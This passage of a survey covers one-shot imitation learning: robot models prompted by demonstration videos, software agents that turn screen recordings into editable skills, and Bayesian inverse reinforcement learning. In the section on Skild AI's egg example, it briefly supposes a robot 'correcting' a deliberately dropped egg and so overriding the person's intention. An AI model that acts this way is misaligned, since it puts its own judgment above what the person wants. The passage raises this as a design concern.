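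The test tasks combined familiar motions with different objects, for example putting a radish in a grey bowl or poking a sponge. ICRT scored 93.3% at poking and 65.0% at picking and placing, where picking up the right object earned half credit. A comparison network that received a picture of the goal instead of a demonstration scored 6.7% at poking, because a sponge looks much the same before and after someone pokes it. The final frame showed the whole goal in block stacking, but it shows almost none of it in poking, so the robot has to infer the task from the motion.

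*A Hierarchical Spatiotemporal Action Tokenizer for In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2026) keeps ICRT's overall scheme but criticises its simple action encoding for lacking smoothness.

### Training on invented tasks

Recording scenes with several possible tasks is slow. *Instant Policy* (Vosylius and Johns, 2024) instead generates demonstrations in simulation. A program places random objects from a library of 3D shapes in a scene, picks random points on or near them, and moves a virtual gripper from one point to the next. Sometimes it attaches an object to the gripper to imitate a grasp. It then rearranges the objects and repeats the sequence, which gives several "pseudo-demonstrations" of the same meaningless task. The network learns to predict the actions in the last one from the others. Training used the equivalent of about 700,000 pseudo-demonstrations.

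A network can hardly guess a random task from the scene, so this training makes it rely on the prompt. The movements don't have to be physically possible. The network has to learn how to transfer a sequence of gripper positions from one arrangement of objects to another. It receives the objects as 3D point clouds without colour and reduces each demonstration to ten waypoints.

Trained only on generated data and prompted with two demonstrations, the network succeeded in 71% of trials on 24 simulated tasks. After further training that included demonstrations of 12 of these tasks, it succeeded in 97% of trials on those 12 and 82% on the other 12. On a real robot, after fine-tuning on five other tasks, it succeeded in 88.75% of trials across 16 everyday tasks. Cutting the prompt from two demonstrations to one lowered average success in simulation by 12%.

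One demonstration was a bigger handicap when the object was new. Vosylius and Johns demonstrated four tasks with some objects and tested them with others of the same kind:

| Demonstrations in the prompt, each with different objects | Success with a new object |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 52.5% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 90% |

In one of the four tasks, the robot had to put a mug on a plate. It succeeded in 7 of 10 trials after one demonstration and in 9 of 10 after three or four. In another, it had to unplug a charger, and it never succeeded with fewer than three demonstrations. This fits Ogawara and colleagues' argument that one demonstration cannot show which details are essential, in this case which parts of an object's shape matter.

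Instant Policy also depends on being shown the procedure. When the prompt contained only the final waypoint, success fell by 71%. Its random training tasks had taught the network very little about what people usually want or how they go about it, so it couldn't fill in the missing steps. GEN-1.5 and S1, by contrast, were trained on data full of people doing sensible things, so they can fill in a great deal. This makes it harder to tell what they took from the demonstration.

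### Keeping the video in a changing network

A long demonstration is expensive to keep in a transformer's input, because the robot has to consult all of it for every action. RoboTTT, from Nvidia and two universities, stores the demonstration in the weights of small networks that keep changing while the robot works. Jiang and colleagues update these "fast weights" *W* at each step:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_W \lVert f_W(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2, \qquad \text{output} = f_{W_t}(q_t)$$

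The larger model computes the key *k*ₜ, the value *v*ₜ and the query *q*ₜ from the current moment, and η is the step size. As in *WAM-TTT*, the updates store the video in the small network *f*, and a query from the robot's own attempt later retrieves the relevant part. The fast weights stay the same size however long the recording is. The researchers trained the model on sequences of up to 8,000 steps, or nearly four and a half minutes.

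One test of RoboTTT's one-shot imitation used an electronics kit with about 80 possible assemblies, which differ in their components and in the order of the steps. The robot trained on human videos and robot recordings of 20 assemblies. It then had to build new combinations from the same kit, given one human video of each. Every trial had the same written instruction, "assemble circuit", so only the video could identify the right assembly. RoboTTT succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. A version with a simpler kind of memory never succeeded, because it picked up the wrong parts or assembled them in the wrong order.

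RoboTTT's training loss excludes the human video, just as ICRT's excludes the prompt. Jiang and colleagues use the same method to teach RoboTTT to recover from mistakes. They train it on expert corrections, as DAgger does, but also include its own failed actions as context and exclude them from the loss, so it can learn which correction goes with which failure. This improved its score on assembling a toy car by 36%. Ordinary training on the corrections improved RoboTTT and the simpler memory model by an average of 13%.

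### One-shot learning that nobody trained for

ICRT, Instant Policy and RoboTTT all train on recordings that their developers had matched by task. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, GEN-1.5 instead trained for over eight months on random continuous stretches of recorded physical activity from homes, warehouses, factories and other places. Its developers then found that they could insert a recording of a task into its 30-second memory and the robot would perform that task.

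The prompts last 3 to 12 seconds. They normally contain actions as well as camera images, and come either from a person using a pair of handheld grippers or from a robot. In some cases the robot could also reproduce a task after someone performed it with bare hands in front of its cameras. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time. After ten gradient steps on five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) per task, it succeeded 83% of the time. Generalist AI reports standard deviations of 10 and 9 percentage points for these averages but doesn't explain whether they measure variation between tasks or between repeated tests.

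Nobody knows why the ability appeared. Generalist AI suggests that, because physical work is repetitive, the model may have learned to detect a cycle and extend it. For example, if a recording shows a warehouse worker shelving boxes, how the worker handled the first three helps predict how they will handle the fourth. If this is right, the ordinary training data already contained something like ICRT's joined recordings, without anyone having to join them. A prompt still differs from anything in training, because the scene jumps from the end of the demonstration to the start of the robot's attempt.

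"Not trained for" refers to the way of learning, and the tasks themselves may have been familiar. The company says it didn't plan the training data around the test tasks, but data from homes and workplaces probably includes people opening jars. It found that ten gradient steps changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, and compares such quick adaptation to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". It is unclear how much of the 59% comes from the prompt, because the announcement doesn't give a success rate for the same ten tasks without one.

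Prompts can at least direct the robot from one task to another. The developers put two recordings into the memory, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did both tasks in sequence, making movements in between that neither recording contained. Demonstrations from a simulator also worked as prompts for the real robot, although the training data included no simulated scenes.

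### Video prompts and written prompts

Skild AI's founders, Deepak Pathak and Abhinav Gupta, had each co-written an earlier paper on one-shot imitation. Pathak's used the TurtleBot, and Gupta's used the transformer. For S1, their company returned to training with demonstrations, on a much larger scale. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes training data in which the demonstration alone specifies the task and may come from a different scene, camera angle or body. The data includes human videos, glove recordings, simulation and teleoperation. The company has promised details of the method in later posts.

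In its main examples, S1 pots a plant, cooks a pancake, makes filter coffee and assembles a kit, none of which it had trained on. These tasks last up to ten minutes. For the plant, a person wearing a camera recorded one video, and the robot started work 11 minutes after the recording began.

To measure what a video prompt adds, Skild AI trained two kinds of model on the same data, with the same computing power and, apart from the part that processes the prompt, the same design. One received a video of the task and the other a written instruction. The company repeated this with different amounts of training data and reports these success rates:

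| | Tasks seen in training, 1,000 hours of data | Unseen tasks, 100,000 hours of data |
|---|---|---|
| Video prompt | 43% | 66% |
| Written prompt | 53% | 9% |

With little data, the written prompt worked better on familiar tasks. Skild AI attributes this to the amount of detail in a video, which a model can overfit to. With more data, the video prompt worked better on familiar tasks too. These models were trained on a filtered part of S1's data, so S1 may do better or worse.

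A video shows a robot which movements to make as well as the goal, so the gap of 57 percentage points on unseen tasks doesn't measure how much better a video conveys the goal. "Flip the pancake" is a clear goal, but a robot that has never flipped anything may not know which movements the words refer to. Skild AI makes much the same point, and adds that a demonstration selects one way of doing a task, while language allows many.

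Written instructions work much better when the robot already has the skill. On the electronics kit, Jiang and colleagues' robot built 13 of 20 circuits from written instructions, about the same rate as from video (6 of 10). Patel and colleagues' laundry robot, which already knew the folds, did better with a written instruction than with a demonstration. So the 9% figure is probably due more to missing skills than to misunderstood instructions.

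Low scores on unseen tasks are also common among other models. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with 18 simulated training tasks and 23 different test tasks, ten of which involved neither objects nor motions from the training tasks. None of the existing models tested performed well on the new tasks. The benchmark predates GEN-1.5 and S1 and covered only open-source models. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid cautions in *Skild AI, il robot impara un compito guardando un solo video* that S1's figures come from its developer and have not been independently verified.

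To estimate how many demonstrations one video replaces, Skild AI also fine-tuned the written-prompt model on the unseen tasks with between 1 and 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations. By interpolation, that model would match the video-prompted one after about 380 demonstrations, which would take 63 hours to record if each took ten minutes. With 2,000 demonstrations, the fine-tuned model reached 86%, so a company that needs a robot to do one job all year might still prefer to collect the data.

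### What 66% per step means

The 66% is the average success rate for individual steps of a task. When the robot failed a step, a person corrected the scene so that the robot could attempt the next one. This let the testers grade every step, but the 66% doesn't measure how often the robot would finish a whole task by itself.

Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which succeeds with a probability of 66%, and no step's result affects another's. The chance that all ten succeed is then

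$$0.66^{10} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6%. With the written prompt's 9% per step, it would be about three in a hundred billion.

The 1.6% figure assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, so the real figure could be well above or below it. The steps may succeed or fail together. If the robot interprets the video correctly in half of its runs, and succeeds at 92% of the steps in those runs but only 40% in the rest, the average is still 66%, but the chance of a perfect run is about 22%. Some steps may also be much harder than others. With nine steps at 72% and one at 12%, the average is again 66%, but the chance of a perfect run drops to 0.6%.

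Human help may also raise the average, because after a person repairs a failed step, the robot may start the next one from a tidier position than it would have reached by itself. S1 can also retry a failed action, so a run with mistakes may still succeed. Skild AI shows complete runs of its long tasks but doesn't report what share of runs succeed without help.

For these reasons, the 66% isn't directly comparable to GEN-1.5's 59%, which is for short tasks, or HOST's 62%, which is based on people's judgments of whole trials.

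### A cup in place of a watering can

Skild AI argues that its training forces the model to learn the demonstrator's intent, and gives three examples. In one video, a person waters a plant with a watering can, and the robot, which has only a cup of water, uses that instead. In another, a person fills a glass with juice, but the robot's glass is already nearly full, so the robot only tops it off. In the third, the demonstrator drops an egg too early and makes a mess, and the robot performs the step in a controlled way. The company concludes that S1 treats a demonstration as "a specification of the goal, not a trajectory to reproduce".

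The examples rule out exact copying, because a robot that repeated the recorded pour would have spilled the juice, and one that looked only for a watering can would not have watered the plant. Using a cup instead of the watering can is the same kind of substitution as using a napkin for the missing coaster, which HOST's tests left open.

But a less interesting explanation is that nearly everything in the training data shows competent behaviour. People stop pouring when a glass is full and rarely drop eggs on purpose. A model trained to predict what happens next in such data will tend to handle an egg carefully whatever the demonstrator did with it. Skild AI makes this more likely by screening its data for precision and coherence, and says it spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar on collection. In a later post on training robots by competition, Skild AI describes models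 like S1 as "capped at human capability" because they learn from human data.

With GEN-1.5, such habits clearly didn't come from the demonstrator. Generalist AI fine-tuned versions of the model on recordings of a single block going into a single bowl. Some of the resulting models also sorted blocks by colour or category, which nobody had demonstrated. Another version, trained for one gradient step on five minutes of such recordings, removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl. A third had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. It also used a banana as a brush, and when it had a dustpan, it used that to lift the block and tip it into the bowl.

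Removing the paper and using the dustpan look like signs that the model had inferred the goal, while sorting the blocks looks like a behaviour carried over from earlier training. All of these examples came from fine-tuned models, so they don't show what a model can do from a single prompt. However, the company found that models improvised more when they had received less fine-tuning, which suggests that such behaviour comes from their original training.

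In many homes, it makes no difference whether a robot saves the egg because it understood the person or because robots like it always handle eggs gently, but it would matter if the person wanted something unusual. Someone testing a new egg carton may drop the egg deliberately, and a robot that "corrects" this has overridden the person's intention. Separating the two explanations would require showing the robot the same action once as an accident and once on purpose, as some of the tests with infants and machines described later do. Skild AI's examples include only the accident. Each is a single case, and the company doesn't report how many attempts it made. It writes in its summary that S1 "occasionally" improves on the demonstration, but uses "often" in the passage about the egg.

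Skild AI reported a more systematic test, in which the testers varied how much the robot's scene differed from the video. The video-prompted model still worked well when they moved objects by up to 30 centimetres or replaced them with others that serve the same purpose. Its performance fell significantly when they placed the objects so that the robot had to perform half of its actions with the other arm.

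In that last case, the goal was the same as in the video, and only the way to reach it had changed. Lack of skill with the other arm may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. In a related test, the testers moved the scene away from the training conditions, again until half of the actions needed the other arm, and the written-prompt model lost up to three times as much performance as the video-prompted one. Skild AI explains that a user can give the video-prompted model a new demonstration with a plan that fits the new layout. The model therefore seems to take both the goal and the plan from the video, and it has trouble when it must reach the same goal with a different plan that it hasn't been shown.

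## Software agents shown a task once on a screen

An agent that operates a computer or phone can write down its interpretation of a recorded task, and the user can correct the text before the agent repeats the task. Skild AI, by contrast, could judge what S1 had learned from a video only by its movements. A software agent also uses the same controls as the person demonstrating the task, as in the Minecraft experiments, and a recorder can log every click.

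### Which values to keep

Researchers have studied programming by demonstration, in which a user performs a task and the computer turns the recording into a program, since the 1980s. The simplest version is a macro recorder, which replays the same clicks and keystrokes. More flexible systems must distinguish recorded values that stay constant from those that change between uses.

Suppose an employee takes a taxi to a client on 12 March and files an expense claim the same day, while an agent records her screen. In April she asks the agent to file a claim for a train ticket.

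| Field | Recorded value | Rules that fit the recording | Sensible choice in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 March | Always 12 March; the day of filing; the date on the receipt | Look it up on the receipt |
| Amount | £48.60 | Always £48.60; the total on the receipt | Look it up on the receipt |
| Cost centre | 4410 | Always 4410; the code for the client she visited | Ask her |
| Approver | Priya Shah | Always Priya Shah; the employee's manager; whoever runs the cost centre | Look it up in the staff directory, and ask if that doesn't settle it |

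The rules combine into 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 programs, all of which would have filled in the March form the same way. General knowledge about expenses rules out the fixed date and the fixed amount, which leaves 12. Choosing among those requires knowledge of this company. For example, if the directory lists Shah as the employee's manager but somebody else runs cost centre 4410, the last approver rule is wrong.

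SMARTedit, an earlier system that automates repetitive text edits, starts with a large set of possible generalisations and uses the user's recorded edits to rule some out, according to *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026). A second expense claim, filed two days after a trip, would rule out "the day of filing" as a candidate in the same way. When several candidates remain, SMARTedit and the spreadsheet tool FlashFill rank them, while Wrangler and SUGILITE consult the user through previews and confirmations, according to *ValiAssist* (2026). *AutoRPA* (2026) avoids much of the guessing because it works from several runs and takes its variables from a task template supplied in advance.

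Ranking suits a spreadsheet better than an expense claim. The user sees a wrong guess in a spreadsheet at once and can undo it, but a claim sent to the wrong approver is harder to take back.

### Turning a phone session into sentences

*LearnAct* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to describe what a phone user did. The raw recording contains screenshots and actions such as a click at certain coordinates. For each action, the model receives the screenshots from before and after it, along with the user's written instruction, and generates a sentence that names the screen, the action and its purpose. One of the paper's examples is "On Search Page, click the search box, to enter keywords". The model also records facts that later steps may need, such as the price of a phone in a shopping task.

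LearnAct stores these descriptions with the original instruction. When a new instruction arrives, the system retrieves the demonstration with the most similar instruction. It represents the instructions as lists of numbers and compares those, as MT3 does for the shapes of objects. Another model chooses each action based on the new instruction, the current screen, its earlier actions and the retrieved demonstration. Because retrieval compares only the instructions, "claim for a taxi" and "claim for a client dinner" would probably match closely, even if the company has different rules for meals.

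The accompanying benchmark, LearnGUI, has 2,252 offline tasks and 101 online ones. In the offline tests, the agent predicts each next action in a session recorded by a person. These tests cover 251 tasks in nine apps, and the demonstrations show similar tasks in the same app. In the online tests, the agent has to complete tasks in a live phone environment.

| Model | Correct actions offline: no demonstration | Correct actions offline: one demonstration | Tasks completed online: no demonstration | Tasks completed online: one demonstration |
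|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3% | 51.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 9.9% | 21.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 77.5% | 82.8% | 18.1% | 32.8% |

Gemini's gain of 32 points, the paper's headline result, is in accuracy on single actions. Liu and colleagues left Gemini out of the online tests because it completed few tasks in preliminary trials, despite its higher accuracy. The online gains of 11 and 15 points are better evidence that a demonstration helps an agent finish a task.

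Much of Gemini's offline gain also has little to do with the particular task. With a retrieved demonstration and written descriptions, its accuracy was 51.7%. When the researchers replaced that demonstration with a randomly chosen one and kept the written descriptions, accuracy was 41.6%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from seeing some demonstration, perhaps because it showed the model what a correct action looks like. With the retrieved demonstration but no written descriptions, accuracy was 40.6%.

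The offline scoring is also lenient about values copied from the demonstration. Typed text counts as correct if its F1 score, a measure of overlap with the right answer, exceeds 0.5. Suppose the correct entry is "Taxi 14 March" and the agent copies "Taxi 12 March" from the demonstration. If F1 is calculated over whole words, two of the three match, so the score is 0.67 and the wrong date counts as correct.

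### Changing the file names

In *ShowUI-Aloha*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested desktop agents in a way that penalises copying. Their recorder captures the screen at 30 frames per second along with every mouse and keyboard event. Software merges the events into actions and marks each click on the screenshot with a red cross. For each step, GPT-4o then describes what is on the screen, what the user seems to intend, what the user did, and what should happen next. When a user types into the taskbar's search box, for instance, it describes the apparent intent as finding and possibly opening GitHub Desktop.

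The researchers used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. For each task, a tester demonstrated an altered version. If the agent had to copy all notebooks whose names end in "failed" into a new folder, the tester might demonstrate copying a picture called "pikachu" from one folder to another. The agent then had one attempt at the original task. It completed 217 tasks (60.1%), including 42 of 46 in the Chrome browser but only 35 of 93 that involved several applications.

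Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks with and without demonstrations. Agents completed 63.3% of the tasks with the written trace and 36.7% without it. The difference is only eight tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. One example shows how a demonstration can help. In a task to edit a file and commit the change with GitHub Desktop, the demonstrator first copied the edited file into the project's folder. An agent without the demonstration skipped this step, found no changes to commit and got stuck.

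In these tests the instruction includes the new file names, so the agent has to replace the recorded values but doesn't have to work out where to find the new ones. The expense example is harder, because "file a claim for this ticket" doesn't include a cost centre.

*Work2Skill* (2026) uses 350 recorded demonstrations, which include the names of the buttons and fields that the person used where these are available. An agent drafts a "skill", a text file of instructions for later use, and revises it while referring back to the recording. The agent is instructed to replace specific inputs with descriptions of where they come from, and to keep selection rules, calculations and conditions for stopping. With skills, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scored 3.1 to 7.5 points higher on 286 OSWorld tasks and 4.7 to 10.5 points higher on 64 office and everyday tasks. These gains are smaller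 than ShowUI-Aloha's, perhaps because newer models need less help, although the scoring also differs. In this comparison the agents repeated the tasks that people had demonstrated, so wrongly keeping a recorded value in a skill would not have lowered their scores.

Tencent's *UI-Mate* (2026) divides a demonstration into subtasks, each with a goal, a test for completion and a list of suggested actions. The agent gets the detailed actions for only the current subtask, and moves on when the screen meets the test. On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration raised the success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. These demonstrations were recordings of a stronger agent completing the same tasks, so the result shows that the agent can better execute a known procedure, not that it can adapt one. A separate set of 45 tasks in the benchmark is meant to measure adaptation, using human recordings of related but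 different tasks.

### Assistants with a record button

In 2025, Google announced a feature called "Teach and Repeat" for Project Mariner, an agent that used the web. Peters, in *Google is bringing an ‘Agent Mode’ to the Gemini app*, quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai: "you can show your task once, and it learns a plan for similar tasks". According to Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner*, users could see an outline of the agent's decisions while it worked, and could stop it or take over. Google closed Mariner on 4 May 2026 and moved the technology into other products, according to AI Directory's *Google shuts down Project Mariner*.

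OpenAI added Record & Replay to the Mac version of its Codex app on 18 June 2026, as Vaughan (2026) reports in *Record and Replay*. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* uses an expense report as its first example and promises "an inspectable, editable skill". According to the documentation, OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the skill covers when to use the workflow, which inputs it needs, what steps to follow and how to verify the result. OpenAI advises users to name their goal and the inputs that may vary before they record, and to add hidden preferences afterwards, such as default values and decision points. They supply the new values when they use the skill. This leaves much of the old problem of telling constants from variables to the user, who is most likely to know the answer.

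Anthropic followed in July with a similar feature for Claude on the Mac, which Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) covered on the 21st. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, a user can record for about ten minutes and talk while working. The company recommends talking because speech can explain what the screen can't show, such as why the user skips a step or how they choose between two options. Claude then proposes a skill, and the user can read all of it before saving or dismissing it, and can edit it later. Anthropic doesn't keep the video or audio, but it does keep screenshots, which the user can check the text against.

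Claude's browser extension has an older-style recorder, which works only in the classic side panel. The instructions in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* include no separate review step: the user stops recording and saves the workflow as a shortcut. The user can edit the shortcut or schedule it to run daily, weekly, monthly or annually.

The research system *ALLOY* (2025) shows the inferred workflow as a diagram of tasks. Users can edit the diagram and extend it to new situations in ordinary language.

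### A written interpretation can be corrected, if somebody spots the error

If a software agent writes "Cost centre: always 4410" after watching an employee file one claim, she can change that line in a few seconds, without recording a second claim or waiting for a failure. Nobody can read from a robot's adapted weights whether it learned "this mug" or "any cup".

A skill written as text can also leave a question open. *Work2Skill* instructs its agent that, when the recording doesn't resolve an uncertainty, the skill must either include a check the agent can make on the screen or state the limitation. A line such as "ask which client the trip was for" keeps both cost-centre rules available until the user answers. The next section covers methods that instead assign probabilities to several possible goals.

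But the description is still a guess. ShowUI-Aloha's model infers the user's intention from screenshots and input events, and LearnAct's model writes down a purpose for each click, whether or not the person had it in mind. *Work2Skill* automatically checks the finished file's structure and whether the agent inspected the required evidence, but not whether the procedure is correct.

A user reviewing the description may miss the errors that matter most. "Approver: Priya Shah" looks right to an employee whose last claim Shah approved. It becomes wrong only when the employee changes department or claims against another cost centre, so the employee would have to think of those cases to notice the error. "Approver: the employee's manager, currently Priya Shah" is easier to correct because it states a rule. The description may also omit a check that the employee made only by eye, such as whether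 the total was below a limit, because a recording can't show it. Narration would help if the employee thought to mention the check.

Even a correct description may not determine what the agent does. *UI-Mate* explicitly treats the written steps as advice, and the agent follows the current screen when the two conflict. This is useful when a button has moved, but it could do harm if the expenses portal automatically fills in the wrong approver and the agent accepts it. OpenAI likewise describes a skill as "reusable context" for the agent, which suggests guidance more than a program the computer must execute line by line.

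Some designs withhold the recording from the acting agent so that the text has more influence on what it does. *Work2Skill*'s acting agent receives the written skill and the new instruction, but not the demonstration. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot agent writes a "Task Memory" from one demonstration and revises it after practice, and the acting agent learns about the demonstration only through that document. Everything the acting agent retains from the demonstration is then in the text and can be edited there. But the model still has habits from its training, so it might enter the department's usual cost centre because most expense forms in its training data worked that way.

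An experimenter could test whether an agent acts for the reasons written in a skill by changing one line, such as the rule for the cost centre, and checking whether the agent changes only that field. The comparisons in LearnAct and ShowUI-Aloha remove the written descriptions or the whole trace at once, so they show that the text improves performance, but not that the agent acts for those reasons.

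## Inferring the goal behind one demonstration

A skill file that contains the line "Approver: Priya Shah" reflects only one interpretation of a recording. Bayesian goal inference keeps several interpretations, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities by comparing what the demonstrator did with what a person with another goal would have done in the same situation.

### Working backwards from effort

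Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from the idea that people choose fairly efficient ways to reach their goals. A planner works forwards from a goal to actions, and Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{surroundings}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{surroundings})\; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{surroundings})$$

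The last factor is the prior, meaning how probable the goal was before anybody moved. The factor before it is the likelihood, meaning how probable these actions are for a person who has that goal. People make mistakes and take detours, so the likelihood has to allow for some noise. For a single choice among options *x* that all satisfy the goal, each with an effort *c*(*x*), the rule comes down to

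$$P(x \mid \text{goal}) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta c(x')}}$$

where β is the demonstrator's rationality. A person with β = 0 picks among the options at random, and a person with a very high β always takes the cheapest.

Suppose that carrying the mug to the coaster costs 5 units of effort, that a bare spot nearer the shelf costs 2, and that β = 1. Somebody who only wants the mug off the shelf could use either place, and would choose the coaster with probability

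$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5} + e^{-2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3}} \approx 0.047$$

Someone who wants the mug on the coaster has only one option and takes it with probability 1. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, choosing the coaster raises the probability of "mug on the coaster" to 1/(1 + 0.047), or about 95%. The evidence is the three extra units of effort, which someone in a hurry to save the mug would have had little reason to exert.

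The 95% depends on numbers that aren't in the video. With β = 0.5, it drops to 85%, because a careless person might have gone to the coaster anyway. If the observer thought beforehand that people are ten times more likely to rescue mugs than to tidy them, it drops to 68%. If sliding the mug back to the middle of the shelf was also an option, at a cost of 1, it rises to 99%.

It also compares only two readings. "Put the mug at this spot" and "put any cup on a coaster" predict the same choice with certainty, since the coaster stood at that spot and the mug was the only cup. If all four readings start out equally likely, the first three end at 33% each and the rescue at 2%. A hundred identical recordings would nearly eliminate the rescue but leave the odds among the other three at their prior values. The odds between "on the coaster" and "at this spot" can change only if the coaster is moved.

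### Do people reason this way?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested the idea on 16 people, who watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 people watched a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the dot had been heading for at an earlier point. The researchers compared the ratings with three versions of the Bayesian model, and with a simple rule that picks whichever goal the dot last moved towards. The table shows how closely the predictions of each model and the rule correlated with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

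| Assumption about the dot | Judgments during the movement | Judgments about an earlier point |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| It has one fixed goal but may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Its goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The best Bayesian model does only slightly better than the simple rule, because most paths make the goal obvious and almost any method finds it. The informative trials had a wall with a gap. When the dot went round the wall instead of taking the gap, which was a shortcut to goal B, viewers rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even while the dot's latest steps fitted both. Under the simple rule, the two goals were about equally likely. Viewers seem to have considered a route the dot could have taken but didn't, much as the mug calculation takes account of the bare spot.

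### From a list of goals to any reward

Somebody has to write down the four readings of the mug video before the calculation can start. Ramachandran and Amir avoid the list in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They allow any reward function *R*, and give the probability that the demonstrator takes action *a* in situation *s* as

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\alpha Q^*(s, a, R)}$$

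*Q*\* is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after that action if they act as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The parameter α has the same role as β above, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole demonstration, and then by a prior, gives a probability for every reward function.

The prior can encode general knowledge about tasks. If a task has a definite goal, for example, the prior can favour rewards that are low in most situations and high in a few. For a set of simulated adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards.

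They also work out what a learner should do while it is still unsure of the goal. To lose as little as possible on average, it should plan with the mean reward, weighting each candidate by its probability. Suppose success is worth 10 units, reaching the old spot still takes 5 units of effort, and reaching the coaster now takes 8. A robot that gives "at this spot" and "on the coaster" 50% each expects a reward of 5 from either place. Minus the effort, the old spot is worth 0 and the coaster −3, so the robot sets the mug on bare wood. At 80% for "on the coaster", the old spot is worth −3 and the coaster 0, so the robot goes to the coaster. Since the recording can't change these probabilities, the prior alone determines where the robot puts the mug.

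If asking the owner took 1 unit of effort, the robot would do better to ask than to act on either guess. With each guess 50% likely to be right, it could expect ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 − 1 = 2.5 units by asking. Ramachandran and Amir's framework doesn't include questions, but a robot would need the probabilities it produces to decide whether to ask.

The drawback is the amount of computation, because evaluating a candidate reward requires finding the best behaviour under it, and there are infinitely many candidates. Ramachandran and Amir sample them by changing the reward a little at a time, keeping or rejecting each change according to its probability, and updating the previous best behaviour instead of starting again. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 situations, their method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm that returns one answer. A camera image can take vastly more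 than 1,000 values, and the method also requires knowing what each action would do.

### Learning which goals are likely

Writing a prior by hand is hard when the input is an image. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn one from earlier tasks. Their method, MandRIL, has the same structure as the gradient-step imitation that co-author Chelsea Finn and her colleagues had published the year before, except that the network outputs a reward instead of a robot command.

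MandRIL uses a standard noisy-demonstrator model in which a whole path τ with total reward *R*(τ) has a probability proportional to *e*^*R*(τ). The loss on a demonstration is −log *p*(τ), so it is low when the learned reward makes the demonstrated path probable. Its gradient with respect to the reward is simple:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r} = (\text{visits expected under the current reward}) - (\text{visits in the demonstration})$$

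Suppose that under the current reward a person would go to the coaster 30% of the time and the bare spot 70% of the time, and the demonstrator goes to the coaster. The gradient is −0.7 at the coaster and +0.7 at the bare spot, so a gradient descent step raises the coaster's reward and lowers the bare spot's.

As in the earlier method, training adapts the network on some demonstrations of a task and tests it on others. It then changes the starting weights so that the adapted reward makes the test demonstrations more probable.

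The starting weights then act as the prior, because a few gradient steps can reach only the rewards nearby. In a simple linear model, this is equivalent to finding the single most probable reward under a bell-shaped prior centred on those weights. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is only rough for a deep network. Like Yu and colleagues' method, theirs gives one answer and discards the rest of the distribution.

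In the first test, an agent sees a map from above with three objects from a set of 100. One object is the goal and the other two are obstacles. The demonstrator also prefers dirt to grass. The agent learns the reward on one map and must use it on another where the same objects are in different places, so a reward tied to a location fails. MandRIL did well on the new map with only a few demonstrations. Learning a reward from scratch took about 20 demonstrations to match it, and networks that received the demonstration as an input mostly memorised it.

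The second test uses first-person views of simulated houses. The agent either goes to an object or place, or fetches an object and takes it somewhere. The table shows success rates with five demonstrations per task.

| Method | Fetching, familiar houses | Navigating, familiar houses | Fetching, new houses | Navigating, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
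| Reward learned from nothing | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| MandRIL before any demonstration | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

The learned prior adds 8 to 10 points on fetching tasks and very little on navigation tasks. Xu and colleagues' combined score for MandRIL in familiar houses, 77.3%, looks too high. Its separate fetching and navigation scores would average about 72% if weighted by the mix of tasks that the other methods' scores imply.

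Most of the gap between the reward methods and behavioural cloning comes from having a reward at all. But the reward methods also plan with a complete model of what each action does in the house, which a cloned policy doesn't use. This makes the comparison less fair than it looks, and a robot in a real kitchen has no such model. The house results also come from five demonstrations, so they don't show how well the prior works with one.

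### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

More recordings don't always help. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal. In every situation *s*, the demonstrated action π(*s*) must be at least as good as each alternative *a*:

$$Q^*(s, \pi(s), R) \ge Q^*(s, a, R)$$

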